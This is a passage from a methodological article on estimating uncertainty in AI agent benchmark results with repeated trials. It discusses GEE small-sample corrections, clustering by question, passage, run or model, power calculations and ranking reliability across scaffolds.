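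The uncorrected standard errors were 14% too small on average with 12 clusters and 3% too small with 54. With 24 or fewer clusters, the uncorrected 95% intervals covered the true effect less than 93.6% of the time in every scenario. With 54 clusters, coverage was still below 93.6% in 44% of scenarios. The Kauermann–Carroll and Fay–Graubard standard errors had little bias with 12 or more clusters under an independence structure, while the Mancl–DeRouen standard errors were 6% too large on average in the first phase.

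The exchangeable structure again caused problems in scenarios with 300 observations per cluster, where the Kauermann–Carroll standard errors averaged 91% too large because the matrix inversion was unstable. An approximate version of the correction avoided this. For trials with fewer than 50 clusters, the paper recommends an independence structure with either correction and a t distribution, and allows an exchangeable structure only in some cases with large clusters.

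The choice of correction can change a conclusion. The paper reanalyses a trial of a tuberculosis test in 14 laboratories, with 3,924 observations. With an independence working correlation, the odds ratio was 1.65, and the uncorrected interval ran from 1.19 to 2.30 ($p=0.003$). With the Fay–Graubard correction and five degrees of freedom, the interval ran from 0.97 to 2.80 ($p=0.06$).

*Cluster randomised trials with a binary outcome* (Thompson, Leyrat and colleagues, 2022) covers parallel trials, in which each cluster receives only one treatment. The study varied the number of clusters from 8 to 30 and their average size from 10 to 1,000. With 12 or fewer clusters and an independence structure, Fay–Graubard standard errors were 6% too large on average and Kauermann–Carroll standard errors were 2% too small. The Fay–Graubard version kept false positives at or below the intended rate in nearly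 all scenarios, but it had less power than a t-test on one summary per cluster, by an average of 3% overall and 10% when the within-cluster correlation was 0.1. For trials with 30 or fewer clusters, Thompson and colleagues recommend the t-test or a mixed model over a GEE.

### Why "40 clusters" transfers only roughly

Heagerty's minimum of 40 clusters, like the rule of thumb in these papers, comes from studies where the treatment varies between clusters. A parallel trial with 40 clusters has 20 for each treatment, so each cluster has a leverage of 1/20 and the uncorrected standard error is about 2.5% too small. When every agent attempts all 40 questions, each question has a leverage of 1/40 and the standard error is about 1.3% too small. The loss of power in parallel trials also doesn't apply to a balanced comparison, because in that case the corrected GEE and the t-test on question averages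 give the same interval for the difference in success rates.

The medical rule applies more directly to features of the questions. If only six of 60 questions have a figure, the coefficient for figures depends on those six, no matter how many questions lack one. Stepped-wedge trials fall between the two cases, because each cluster contributes to both conditions but at different times.

Trials that randomise patients within each centre are the closest medical equivalent of benchmarks in which agents attempt the same questions. *Analysis of multicenter clinical trials with very low event rates* reports simulations of such trials with 5, 50 or 100 centres, 5,000 data sets per setting and an exchangeable structure. The ordinary GEE gave too many false positives except in some settings with many centres. The Fay–Graubard correction fixed this, but with few centres it lost power and sometimes failed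 to converge. The outcome occurred in 2% to 10% of the control group, so the results are most relevant to benchmarks that agents nearly always fail.

Forty questions can also be too few when the agents seldom differ. Suppose two consistent agents get identical results on 36 of 40 questions, and on the other four A passes every trial and B fails every trial. The difference is 10 points, with a corrected standard error of 4.8 points. The t-test just reaches significance at the 5% level, but all the evidence comes from four questions. If each of these was equally likely to favour either agent, there would still be a 1/8 chance that all four favoured the same one. An evaluator should therefore count the questions on which the agents differ, as well as the total.

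### Bias in the log-odds

Small samples also bias the coefficients. In a balanced benchmark, an agent's share of passes is an unbiased estimate of its success rate, but converting that share to log-odds introduces bias because the conversion is nonlinear. With 20 questions, five trials per question, a success rate of 0.8 and a within-question correlation of 0.6, the estimated log-odds are too high by about 0.06 on average, which is small next to their standard error of 0.46.

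Touloumis (2026), in *Bias-Reduced GEE via Adjusted Estimating Equations, with Odds-Ratio Extensions*, adds a term to the estimating equation that cancels the largest part of this bias. The recommended version does not require a correct working correlation. In simulations with 20 clusters of four pass-or-fail responses, ordinary GEE with an independence working correlation overestimated a coefficient of 1 by 0.118 on average, compared with 0.034 for the recommended version. With 100 clusters, ordinary GEE's bias was only 0.024. Coverage with 20 clusters rose only from 93.3% to 93.7%, because both methods used a corrected standard error.

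Bias reduction is therefore worth considering for a small benchmark that reports odds ratios, especially if the regression includes predictors other than the agents. Differences in success rates from a balanced comparison do not have this bias.

### Agents that pass or fail every trial

If an agent fails every trial, its log-odds diverge under any working correlation. The software's estimate of them then depends on its iteration limit, as do the odds ratios between this agent and the others. The agent's success rate is still well defined at 0%, but its residuals are all zero, so its sandwich standard error is zero too. The same problems occur if an agent succeeds on every trial.

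In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show zero-width intervals in results from a 20-question tool-use benchmark. They also simulated benchmarks with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, with one trial per question and true accuracies spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time.

Much of that shortfall comes from perfect and zero scores. When true accuracies are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, every number of passes from 0 to 100 is equally likely, so 2 in 101 simulated benchmarks have no failures or no passes. These benchmarks get zero-width intervals, which always miss the true accuracy. Coverage among the rest is about 94.4%. With ten questions, 2 in 11 benchmarks have a perfect or zero score. The usual interval is therefore reasonable for 100 independent questions if the agent's accuracy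 is middling, but not if it is near 0% or 100%.

Bowyer and colleagues also simulated groups of related questions and pairs of models answering the same questions. In both settings, intervals based on the normal distribution contained the true value too rarely when samples were small, even when the intervals accounted for the groups or pairs. For independent questions, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which still has some width when a model scores 0% or 100%. For grouped questions and paired models, they recommend Bayesian models.

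If an agent fails every trial, an evaluator can still bound its success rate. Using one trial per question, chosen in advance, gives $n$ independent scores and a one-sided 95% upper limit of $1-0.05^{1/n}$. With 15 questions the limit is 18%. Treating five attempts at each question as 75 independent trials would give 3.9%, which is justified only if the within-question correlation is zero.

The penalised GEE in *Jeffreys-Type Penalized GEE for Correlated Binary Data with an Odds-Ratio Parameterization*, a companion paper by Touloumis, keeps the coefficients finite. Under independence, with one coefficient per agent, an agent that passes $s$ of $N$ trials gets a fitted success rate of

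$$\hat\mu=\frac{s+\delta}{N+2\delta}$$

The penalty strength $\delta$ is normally 1/2, which is equivalent to adding half a pass and half a failure to the data. The estimated pass rate is then 0.7% after zero passes in 75 trials and 3.1% after zero in 15. Because the formula uses the number of trials, repeating the same 15 questions lowers the estimate even if the agent's results never vary. Nobody has proved that the estimates stay finite for correlation structures other than independence, although the method rarely failed in the simulations.

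In those simulations, the penalised method converged on every data set in which one predictor perfectly separated passes from failures. With 30 or 50 clusters, the bias-reduced GEE met the convergence criterion in up to 99% of these data sets, but every such solution included a standard error of nearly three million or more. The analyst should therefore check the size of the coefficients and their standard errors even when the software reports convergence. Intervals can be poor even when the estimates are finite. When the separation was only partial and there were 30 clusters, the penalised method's 95% intervals for a second coefficient contained the true value as little as 81% of the time.

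### Fifteen questions and 20 agents

A comparison of 20 agents has 19 agent coefficients, and the joint Wald test uses the inverse of their 19-by-19 covariance matrix. The middle matrix of the sandwich estimator is the sum of $U_iU_i'$ over the questions. Each term has rank at most one because all its columns are multiples of $U_i$, so with 15 questions the sum has rank at most 15. The fitted contributions $U_i$ also add up to zero, so any one of them follows from the other 14, and the rank is at most 14. The covariance matrix therefore also has rank at most 14 and cannot be inverted.

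At least five independent combinations of the agent coefficients then have an estimated standard error of exactly zero. This happens because there are too few questions, so more trials cannot fix it. Software that substitutes a generalised inverse will still print a test statistic, but that statistic leaves out these combinations, whose variance the data cannot estimate.

The Mancl–DeRouen, Kauermann–Carroll and Fay–Graubard corrections do not make the matrix invertible, because they only rescale the same 15 contributions. The Morel–Bokossa–Neerchal correction, which Touloumis uses, does make it invertible by adding a multiple of the model-based covariance. But in the directions that the 15 contributions do not span, the test then relies entirely on the assumed correlation, and the purpose of the sandwich estimator was to avoid that reliance.

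Even when the inverse exists, the test is unreliable near the limit. With 30 questions and 20 equally good agents, the Wald statistic averages about 63 if the question-level differences are roughly normal. The 5% chi-squared threshold is 30.1, so the test would nearly always give a false positive. With 300 questions, the average is about 20, close to the chi-squared mean of 19. With few questions, an evaluator can still compare selected pairs of agents, using a t distribution and correcting for multiple tests.

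### Eight tasks in WorkWorlds

Hua and Lian fitted a GEE with only eight clusters. Two experts wrote the eight tasks from events at a real pharmaceutical company, and Hua and Lian wrote 72 scoring criteria, which the experts reviewed. The three agents attempted each task four times with all the files an employee could see and four times with only the files an expert had selected, for a total of 192 runs. Each run received a pass-or-fail score on each criterion for its task, giving 1,728 scores.

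A GEE with an exchangeable correlation structure estimated the gain from the experts' selections at 8.7 percentage points (interval 1.0 to 15.6). Hua and Lian chose a GEE over a mixed model partly because a mixed model would have to estimate the variance between tasks from only eight tasks. But a sandwich formula or a bootstrap must also estimate the uncertainty from only those eight tasks.

The paper gives the pass rates for each task and the overall gain when that task is left out:

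| Task | All files | Selected files | Gain, points | Overall gain without this task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability update | 64.4% | 74.2% | 9.8 | 8.5 |
| Overwrap position | 68.9% | 73.5% | 4.5 | 9.4 |
| Validation defence | 78.7% | 65.7% | −13.0 | 11.8 |
| Authority response | 66.7% | 78.0% | 11.3 | 8.0 |
| Records integrity | 66.7% | 84.3% | 17.6 | 7.4 |
| Supplier-change audit | 59.4% | 86.5% | 27.1 | 6.4 |
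| Shelf-life assessment | 70.0% | 73.3% | 3.3 | 9.1 |
| Qualification sweep | 75.0% | 81.7% | 6.7 | 8.8 |

The gain stays positive whichever task is left out, so no single task is responsible for it. Weighting every task equally gives a gain of 8.4 points. The first expert's selections gave a gain of 9.1 points (interval 2.3 to 14.7), and the second's gave 8.2 points (interval −1.2 to 16.7).

The published interval is probably too narrow. It comes from resampling whole tasks, and every resample draws on the same eight. For a simple average, this bootstrap has the same small-sample bias as the uncorrected sandwich estimator. With a variance divisor of $n$ and the multiplier 1.96, the eight gains in the table give an interval from 0.9 to 16.0, close to the published one. With a divisor of $n-1$ and the t distribution, the interval runs from −1.3 to 18.1, which includes zero.

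Two other calculations give similar results. The variation in the last column gives a jackknife standard error of 3.9 points for the GEE estimate, and with the t multiplier the interval runs from −0.6 to 18.0. A sign-flip test measures how often the total gain would be at least as large, in either direction, if each task's gain were equally likely to be positive or negative. This happens in 20 of the 256 possible patterns, which gives a p-value of 0.08. The evidence for a higher pass rate is therefore suggestive, but weaker than the published interval implies.

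The finding about evidence is firmer. Agents read the necessary documents for 90.4% of criteria with the selected files and 72.8% with all the files. The task-level differences average 17.2 points, with a t interval from 8.5 to 25.9.

Qiu measured how far the coverage of cluster bootstrap intervals can fall below nominal on real benchmark results. For 100 mathematics problems drawn from ten templates, the nominal 95% interval contained the full-pool score 85% of the time. For coding tasks drawn from eight repositories, coverage was 91%, and with two repositories it was 53%. Coverage with eight clusters can be close to nominal, but it depends on how much the clusters differ.

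That is hard to judge from eight tasks. The standard deviation of the gains in the table is 11.6 points, but if the gains were normally distributed, a 95% interval for the true standard deviation would run from 7.7 to 23.7. Two of the gains lie far from the rest, so the distribution may not be normal. More runs of the same tasks would make each task's gain more precise, but they wouldn't show whether losses like the one on validation defence are common.

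### Questions needed to detect a difference

An evaluator can plan the number of questions from the variance of a difference between two agents. To detect a true difference of $d$ with 80% power in a two-sided 5% test, the number needed is about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2}\cdot\frac{2\sigma^2}{K}\left[1+(K-1)\rho_w-K\rho_b\right]$$

The 1.96 sets the false-positive rate, and the 0.84 is the point below which a standard normal variable falls 80% of the time. For a difference of five points, with $\sigma^2=0.24$, five trials per question and a same-agent correlation of $\rho_w=0.6$, the formula gives about 270 questions if the between-agent correlation $\rho_b$ is 0.5, and about 570 if it is 0.3. These are the numbers for other values of $K$:

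| Trials per agent and question | $\rho_b=0.5$ | $\rho_b=0.3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 750 | 1,050 |
| 2 | 450 | 750 |
| 5 | 270 | 570 |
| 10 | 210 | 510 |
| Unlimited | 150 | 450 |

The last row is a lower limit, so under these assumptions 100 questions are too few to detect a five-point difference, however many times each question is repeated. With the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 and five trials per task, the smallest difference detectable with 80% power would be about 9 points at the higher correlation and 13 points at the lower one.

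The required number of questions grows with the inverse square of the difference, so a ten-point difference needs a quarter as many as a five-point difference. For very large differences, the formula gives slightly too few questions because it doesn't account for the t distribution. For 20 points at $\rho_b=0.5$, it gives 17 when about 19 are needed. Correcting for multiple comparisons raises the number considerably, from 270 to about 580 with ten agents and a Bonferroni correction for all 45 pairs.

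The correlations must come from a pilot or from earlier results on the same benchmark. Qiu tested a similar kind of planning, which predicts how much precision a score loses when the problems come from fewer sources. On SWE-bench Verified, with tasks from two repositories, results from three earlier systems predicted the loss of precision for a typical new system with a median error of 1%. On mathematics problems, a pilot with six source questions gave errors from −38% to +20%, and one with 15 gave −11% to +16%.

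Precision still varied a lot between coding systems, so correlations from earlier agents may not hold for a new one. The between-agent correlation matters most, because with five trials per question, lowering it from 0.5 to 0.3 more than doubles the number of questions needed. An evaluator who is unsure of it should plan with the lower value.

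## Is the question the right cluster?

Clustering by question allows for any correlation between trials on the same question, but it assumes that different questions are independent. That assumption fails when benchmark authors write questions in groups, or when something affects a whole run, such as a change to a hosted model on the day of testing.

### Questions that come in groups

Reading tests ask several questions about each passage, and multilingual tests repeat each question in several languages. An agent that misreads a passage will probably get more than one of its questions wrong. Miller calculated standard errors with and without these groups for Anthropic models in 2024:

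| Benchmark | Group | Questions | Groups | Ungrouped error, points | Clustered error, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Passage | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| RACE-H | Passage | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| MGSM | Question in ten languages | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 |

The design effects are about 9.3 for DROP, 1.2 for RACE-H and 3.5 for MGSM. If the groups in each benchmark were equal in size, the correlations between questions in a group would be about 0.54, 0.1 and 0.28 respectively. DROP also has about 16 questions per passage, compared with three in RACE-H.

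Qiu provides newer figures from GSM-Symbolic, which creates variants of school mathematics problems from templates. Every simulated benchmark had 100 problems, but the number of templates varied:

| Templates | Variants of each | Standard deviation of the score, points | Coverage of the ordinary 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2.65 | 99% |
| 50 | 2 | 3.88 | 92% |
| 20 | 5 | 6.62 | 69% |
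| 10 | 10 | 9.24 | 51% |

The ordinary interval was about 13.5 points wide in every row, although the true spread more than tripled. Templates accounted for about three quarters of the variance in success rates between problems.

Code repositories matter much less. Across 129 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, differences between repositories accounted for a median of only 3.4% of the variance. Even so, taking 20 tasks from each of two repositories instead of 40 at random raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points, because a small correlation has a large effect when the groups are large.

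The highest level of grouping, the original question, is easy to miss. GSM-Symbolic's 250 templates come from only 100 original questions, because every question has a template at each of two difficulty levels and half also have one at a third. Qiu first split the templates into two sets within each difficulty level, and most of the original questions in the smaller set also appeared in the larger one.

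Generated data can easily contain thousands of items derived from only a few sentences or prompts. The evaluation set in *KinyaMed* (2026) has 17,942 rows built from nine sentences. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports one test with 5,200 judged outputs but only eight distinct prompts. That paper puts each prompt, its paraphrases and all their outputs in one cluster.

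### Why the higher level is enough

An analyst who clusters by passage doesn't need a second correction for repeated trials. Every trial on a question belongs to the same passage, so the passage cluster already contains all pairs of trials on that question.

In the earlier example of four questions with three trials each, the residuals for the questions summed to 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, and the squares of these sums added up to 5. Suppose questions 1 and 2 share one passage and questions 3 and 4 share another. The residuals for the passages then sum to 2 and −2, and the squares add up to 8. Of this total, 3 comes from individual trials, 2 from pairs of trials on the same question and 3 from pairs on different questions about the same passage. Clustering by passage instead of by question raises the standard error from $\sqrt5/12=0.186$ to $\sqrt8/12=0.236$, although two clusters are far too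 few for a real analysis.

For groups of $m$ questions with $K$ trials each, let $\rho_g$ be the correlation between trials on different questions in the same group. The variance of one agent's average is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)=\frac{\sigma^2}{nK}\left[1+(K-1)\rho+K(m-1)\rho_g\right]$$

With 100 questions, five trials per question, an accuracy of 0.60 and $\rho=0.6$, the standard error was 0.040. It rises to 0.060 if the questions come in 20 groups of five and $\rho_g=0.2$.

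To cluster by passage, the analyst only has to replace the question identifier with the passage identifier in the software. Clustering by passage is still valid if the questions are independent, but the estimated standard error is less reliable because there are fewer clusters.

When two agents answer the same questions, a passage's difficulty cancels out of the difference in their scores if it is the same for both. Clustering still matters if one agent's advantage varies between passages, and Miller gives a clustered formula for the paired differences. Mandujano Reyes compares Miller's approach with a model that adds one random effect per passage. That model assumes the same correlation within every passage, whereas Miller's formula also works if some passages have much more repetitive questions than others. In its simplest form, the model also assumes that a passage has the same effect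 on every agent, so it leaves out any variation in one agent's advantage between passages.

### Influences that cross questions

Trials on unrelated questions can share a random seed, a server, a model version or a grader. An agent with memory can carry a mistake from one question to the next. A sandwich formula clustered by question leaves out the products of residuals from different questions, so it misses dependence between questions.

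Suppose an evaluator runs the whole benchmark five times, and conditions on the day of each run shift every success rate together, with a standard deviation of two percentage points. This adds $0.02^2/5$ to the variance of the average. In the example with a standard error of 0.040, the standard error rises to 0.041. More questions would not reduce the added variance, because it depends only on the number of runs.

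If all five runs take place under the same conditions, the added variance is $0.02^2$ and the total standard error is 0.045. This error cannot be estimated from the scores, because the conditions never vary. Nor can the error from using a single grader that is slightly too lenient. *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) used a second model to regrade 2,750 answers to economics problems and found 97.6% agreement. Regrading can detect a problem with the grader that no choice of cluster could.

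*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) describes several ways in which repeated model calls can be less independent than they look. Providers may update a model without notice, web interfaces may keep memories of earlier conversations, and an evaluator's own software may store an answer and return it whenever the same prompt is repeated. In the last case, five trials provide only one independent answer. Lin recommends using separate sessions, adding a unique identifier to each prompt if stored answers are a risk, and recording the model version and query date.

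Shared conditions are less of a problem in comparisons if they affect both agents equally. To help ensure this, an evaluator can run the agents on the same days, in alternating order and with the same grader. But if agent A ran in March and agent B in June, the difference between their scores includes the effect of any change in the grader or the tools.

Memory is harder to deal with, because if an agent uses what it learned from one question on the next, the only independent unit may be a complete run. The evaluator can reset the memory before each question or, if memory is part of what the benchmark is meant to test, repeat the whole sequence many times in different orders.

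### Two-way clustering

Questions and runs are crossed, because each run includes every question and each question appears in every run. Neither can be nested inside the other. Two-way clustering keeps the product of two residuals if the trials share a question, a run or both:

$$\hat V=\hat V_{\text{question}}+\hat V_{\text{run}}-\hat V_{\text{question and run}}$$

The last term clusters by the combination of question and run, and subtracting it avoids counting the same products twice. GEE software usually accepts only one cluster identifier, so the analyst may have to fit the regression three times and combine the covariance matrices. With an independence working correlation, all three fits give the same coefficients.

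In the four-question example, suppose each question's first trial belongs to one run, its second to another and its third to a third. The residuals in the three runs sum to 1, 0 and −1, and the squares of these sums add up to 2. The corresponding total is 5 when clustering by question and 3 when treating each trial separately. The two-way total is $5+2-3=4$, so the standard error is 0.167. This is lower than the 0.186 from clustering by question alone, even though a shared run effect would raise the true standard error. Three runs are too few to estimate that effect, and in other data the estimated variance can be negative.

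Two-way clustering by question and run needs many questions and many runs. A benchmark with 500 questions and five runs has plenty of questions but too few runs. The method also needs a run identifier that records what the trials actually shared, such as a date or server version. Trials that share neither a question nor a run must still be independent.

The method works better when both sets are large. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) studies how a language model's answers to survey questions change with a biography in the prompt. It has 116 usable questions and 2,700 biographies, and clusters by both. This did not change the coefficients, and the large effects of ideology remained significant, but several small effects of race and age did not.

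### This list or new questions

The right standard error also depends on what the result should generalise to. If the evaluator only wants the agent's accuracy on this list of questions, differences in difficulty between them are not sampling error, so the standard error in the example with 100 questions and five trials each is 0.014 instead of 0.040.

With at least two independent trials per question, the evaluator can estimate this smaller error from the variation within questions:

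$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{fixed}}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)}{K-1}}$$

For agent A in the invented benchmark of six questions, this gives 0.076, compared with 0.167 for new questions.

In the NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call accuracy on the fixed list of questions "benchmark accuracy" and accuracy over the population of questions "generalized accuracy". They point out that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In the earlier comparison with $\rho_w=0.6$ and $\rho_b=0.3$, the standard error of the difference is 0.020 for the fixed list and 0.043 for new questions. A six-point difference is therefore about three standard errors from zero for the fixed list, but only 1.4 for the population.

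There are also targets between these two. An evaluator might want to know how an agent would do on new issues from the same 12 repositories as SWE-bench, or on issues from other repositories:

| The result should apply to | What would change in a repetition | Cluster |
|---|---|---|
| These questions | Only the trials | None, use variation within questions |
| New issues from the same repositories | Issues and trials | Question, within each repository |
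| Issues from new repositories | Repositories, issues and trials | Repository |
| New questions and untested models | Questions, models and trials | Question and model |

In the second row, each repository's share of the questions stays fixed, so differences between repositories are not sampling error either.

### Sampling and assignment determine the level

Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2022) argue in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* that the right level of clustering depends on how the researcher sampled the data and assigned the treatments. Economists often cluster whenever observations in a group are correlated, but they argue that this correlation is neither necessary nor sufficient to justify clustering.

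A simulation in the 2017 draft by Abadie and colleagues shows that clustering can make standard errors too large. The population had 100 clusters of 100,000 units each. A treatment raised the outcome by 1 in half the clusters and lowered it by 1 in the other half, so its average effect was zero. The simulation drew 1% of all units at random and assigned the treatment to each unit separately. Ordinary robust standard errors averaged 0.007, and their 95% intervals contained the true effect 95% of the time. Clustered standard errors averaged 0.051, and their intervals always contained it.

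The clustered standard errors were too large because the sample included all 100 clusters. If those 100 had been drawn at random from 1,000, the clustered standard errors would have been right and the ordinary ones wrong. The data would look the same in both cases, so a researcher cannot decide whether to cluster by checking whether clustering changes the standard error.

Qiu simulated benchmarks from MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems with 35 combinations of subject and difficulty. When each benchmark took all its problems from 12 of these combinations, the ordinary interval covered the true score only 58% of the time, and a correction for clustering raised this to 95%. When every benchmark had the same mix of combinations, the ordinary interval covered the true score 99% of the time. Subject and difficulty explained a lot of the variation in both designs, but they added sampling error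 only when the mix could differ between benchmarks.

Sampling can also be partial. If the evaluator draws $n$ questions at random from a finite pool of $N$ and wants the average for the pool, the variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)=\left(1-\frac nN\right)\frac{\sigma^2\rho}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{nK}$$

In the running example, 100 questions from a pool of 500 give a standard error of 0.037. As $n$ approaches $N$, the first term goes to zero and only the error for a fixed list remains.

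How questions are assigned to prompts matters even when the list of questions is fixed. Suppose an evaluator tests two prompts, each on a random half of the 100 questions, with five trials per question. One prompt may get easier questions by chance. With $\rho=0.6$ and a similar effect on every question, the standard error of the difference is about 0.081, but counting only the variation within questions would give 0.028. If the evaluator tests both prompts on every question, differences in difficulty no longer add error to the comparison on this list.

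In most comparisons of agents, every agent attempts every question, so the right level of clustering depends on how the questions were sampled. This is hard to apply because few benchmark authors draw questions at random from a defined pool. The evaluator instead has to decide what a new version of the benchmark would change. If it would use new passages or templates, the questions should be clustered by passage or template.

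### When authors cluster by model

Clustering by question supports conclusions about the tested agents. The standard error describes how much the estimate would vary if the evaluator drew new questions and ran the same agents again. It does not include variation from drawing other models or scaffolds, however many questions there are.

For example, suppose a new scaffold changes the success rates of four models by 8, 6, 1 and −3 percentage points, an average gain of 3 points. If the question-clustered standard error of that average is 1 point, the scaffold almost certainly helps these four models on average. But the gains have a standard deviation of 5 points. If we treat the models as a random sample, the standard error is 2.5 points, so the evidence that the scaffold would help another model is weak.

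Several authors cluster by model, or by both model and question. Akimitsu tested whether adding an irrelevant passage to 60 economics problems makes models less accurate. Each of 38 models answered four versions of every problem five times. Accuracy fell by 12.3 points, with a standard error of 2.67 points when clustering by both problem and model and 2.56 when clustering by problem alone. Akimitsu wanted to describe language models in general, so including variation between models was reasonable. The study clustered only by problem when estimating the effect on a single model.

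Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) argue in *GYROval*, a benchmark of cultural values, that any ranking of language models requires treating the models as clusters. They also warn that with 11 to 20 models, tests with a nominal error rate of 5% give false positives 8% to 12% of the time.

The warning about small numbers is sound, but the general rule is not. If a regression has a separate coefficient for every agent and an independence working correlation, each agent's residuals sum to zero, so clustering by agent gives every coefficient a standard error of zero. An evaluator who wants to rank 20 particular models needs standard errors that reflect variation between questions. Clustering by model is useful for estimating effects that should hold across models, such as the effect of a prompt.

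*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* takes the opposite position to Didenko and colleagues. It treats questions and prompts as random but models as fixed, because evaluators usually choose particular models and don't want to generalise to a population of them. It counts differences between scaffolds as prompt differences, so they contribute to the error.

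*AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages affect a model's judgments, reports clustering by both question and model for 12 models from five providers. Questions accounted for 6.6% of the variance and models for 2.6%. The right choice of cluster depends on the claim, so model clusters may still be needed despite their smaller share. The author declines to extend the result to untested model families. Even a larger set of models would be an imperfect sample, because models from one developer often share data and training methods and so are not independent.

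### Reliability across tasks, benchmarks and scaffolds

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how far agent rankings generalise. It covers 30,859 agent runs from nine benchmarks in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and 13 in the Harbor Index. The main data set, from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, has 13 scaffolds and 54 models, counting each reasoning setting of a model as a separate model.

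For each of the nine benchmarks, they fitted a Bayesian model to the pass-or-fail scores, with random effects for tasks, models, scaffolds and each pair of these. The reliability of a ranking is the share of variance that comes from lasting differences between the things it ranks. For models tested on $n$ tasks with $s$ scaffolds, it is

$$R=\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2+\sigma_{MT}^2/n+\sigma_{MS}^2/s+\sigma_e^2/(ns)}$$

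Here $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance between models averaged over tasks and scaffolds. The variance $\sigma_{MT}^2$ measures how much models' relative performance changes from task to task, $\sigma_{MS}^2$ measures how much it changes from scaffold to scaffold, and $\sigma_e^2$ is the remaining variation. Adding tasks shrinks only the terms divided by $n$. If $\sigma_{MS}^2$ equals $\sigma_M^2$, reliability with two scaffolds cannot exceed 0.67 however many tasks there are, while with four scaffolds the limit is 0.80.

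Reliability ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for rankings of complete agents (a particular model in a particular scaffold), but only from 0.148 to 0.841 for rankings of the underlying models. Switching scaffolds can therefore change which model looks best, even if each agent's score is precise.

Hardy and colleagues also estimated how well two scaffolds' rankings of the same models on the same tasks would agree. The estimates ranged from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published results. The 95% intervals were wide, at 0.004 to 0.577 for Online-Mind2Web and 0.631 to 0.947 for CORE-Bench Hard.

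Adding unlimited tasks of the same kind to a benchmark would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.097. On Online-Mind2Web, reliability would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153. Spreading a fixed number of tasks over all nine benchmarks helped more, raising projected reliability from 0.44 for a single benchmark to 0.75. Running about 14 tasks per benchmark would give a reliability of 0.71 for $8,144, while running the full set of tasks cost more than $47,000.

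The estimated model effects also agreed with rankings on four other benchmarks better than simple average scores did, with a mean rank correlation of 0.79 compared with 0.46. But three of those comparisons involved only six or seven models, and all four bootstrap intervals for the improvement included zero.

Each of the nine benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds, usually a general one and one built for that benchmark. These are not a random sample of scaffolds, and the estimates for individual benchmarks depend heavily on the statistical model's assumptions. A sandwich variance clustered by scaffold would be useless with so few clusters. Repeated runs of the same language model and scaffold on the same task were also rare, so the analysis could not separate ordinary variation between trials from three-way interactions.

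Reliability also depends on which models are in the ranking. If they are nearly equal, $\sigma_M^2$ is small and reliability is low even on a well-designed benchmark. The coefficients refer to log-odds, so they only roughly describe the stability of rankings based on success rates. To rank models rather than agents, an evaluator still has to run the same models in several scaffolds, because trials in a single scaffold cannot show how the ranking would change in another.

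## When does another method serve better?

A GEE could not have produced Hardy and colleagues' estimates of how much variance comes from models, tasks and scaffolds. Four other methods can also handle repeated trials. They differ in what they estimate (the estimand), what they assume and what they report:

| Method | Estimand | Main assumptions | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEE | Average success rates, marginal odds ratios | Correct equation for the mean; many independent questions | Coefficients for agents and other predictors |
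| Paired differences | Average difference between two agents | Independent questions, each attempted by both agents | One difference with an interval or p-value |
| Cluster bootstrap | Any statistic the analyst can recompute | Many independent questions | An interval for that statistic |
| Question fixed effects | Differences within questions | Enough trials per question, if logistic | Agent coefficients, but none for features of the questions |
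| Mixed model | Question-specific coefficients | Correct distribution of question effects | Also variance components and question difficulties |

### Paired differences of question means

Suppose two agents each make the same number of trials on $n$ questions. Let $d_i=\hat p_{iA}-\hat p_{iB}$ be the difference between their pass rates on question $i$, and $\bar d$ the average of these differences. In the GEE, question $i$ contributes $(\hat p_{iA}-\hat p_A)/n$ to the estimated error in A's success rate and $(\hat p_{iB}-\hat p_B)/n$ to the error in B's. Subtracting one from the other gives $(d_i-\bar d)/n$. The sandwich formula squares these and adds them up:

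$$\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}_{\text{GEE}}=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i(d_i-\bar d)^2,\qquad \widehat{\mathrm{Var}}_{\text{paired}}=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_i(d_i-\bar d)^2$$

Both methods estimate the difference as $\bar d$, and the small gap between their standard errors is the same as for a single agent. The paired analysis is easier to check and gives every question the same weight when trial counts are unequal. A GEE becomes useful when the comparison involves several agents or other predictors.

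On a very small benchmark, the choice of test matters more than the choice between these two formulas. For agents A and B in the invented benchmark of six questions, the uncorrected GEE test on the log-odds scale gives a p-value of 0.03, a paired t-test gives 0.10, and a sign-flip test gives 0.25. The sign-flip p-value is 0.25 because the agents differ on only three questions, all in A's favour, and two of the eight possible sign patterns are at least that extreme. The GEE p-value is not very reliable here because it depends on a normal approximation, which the sign-flip test doesn't need.

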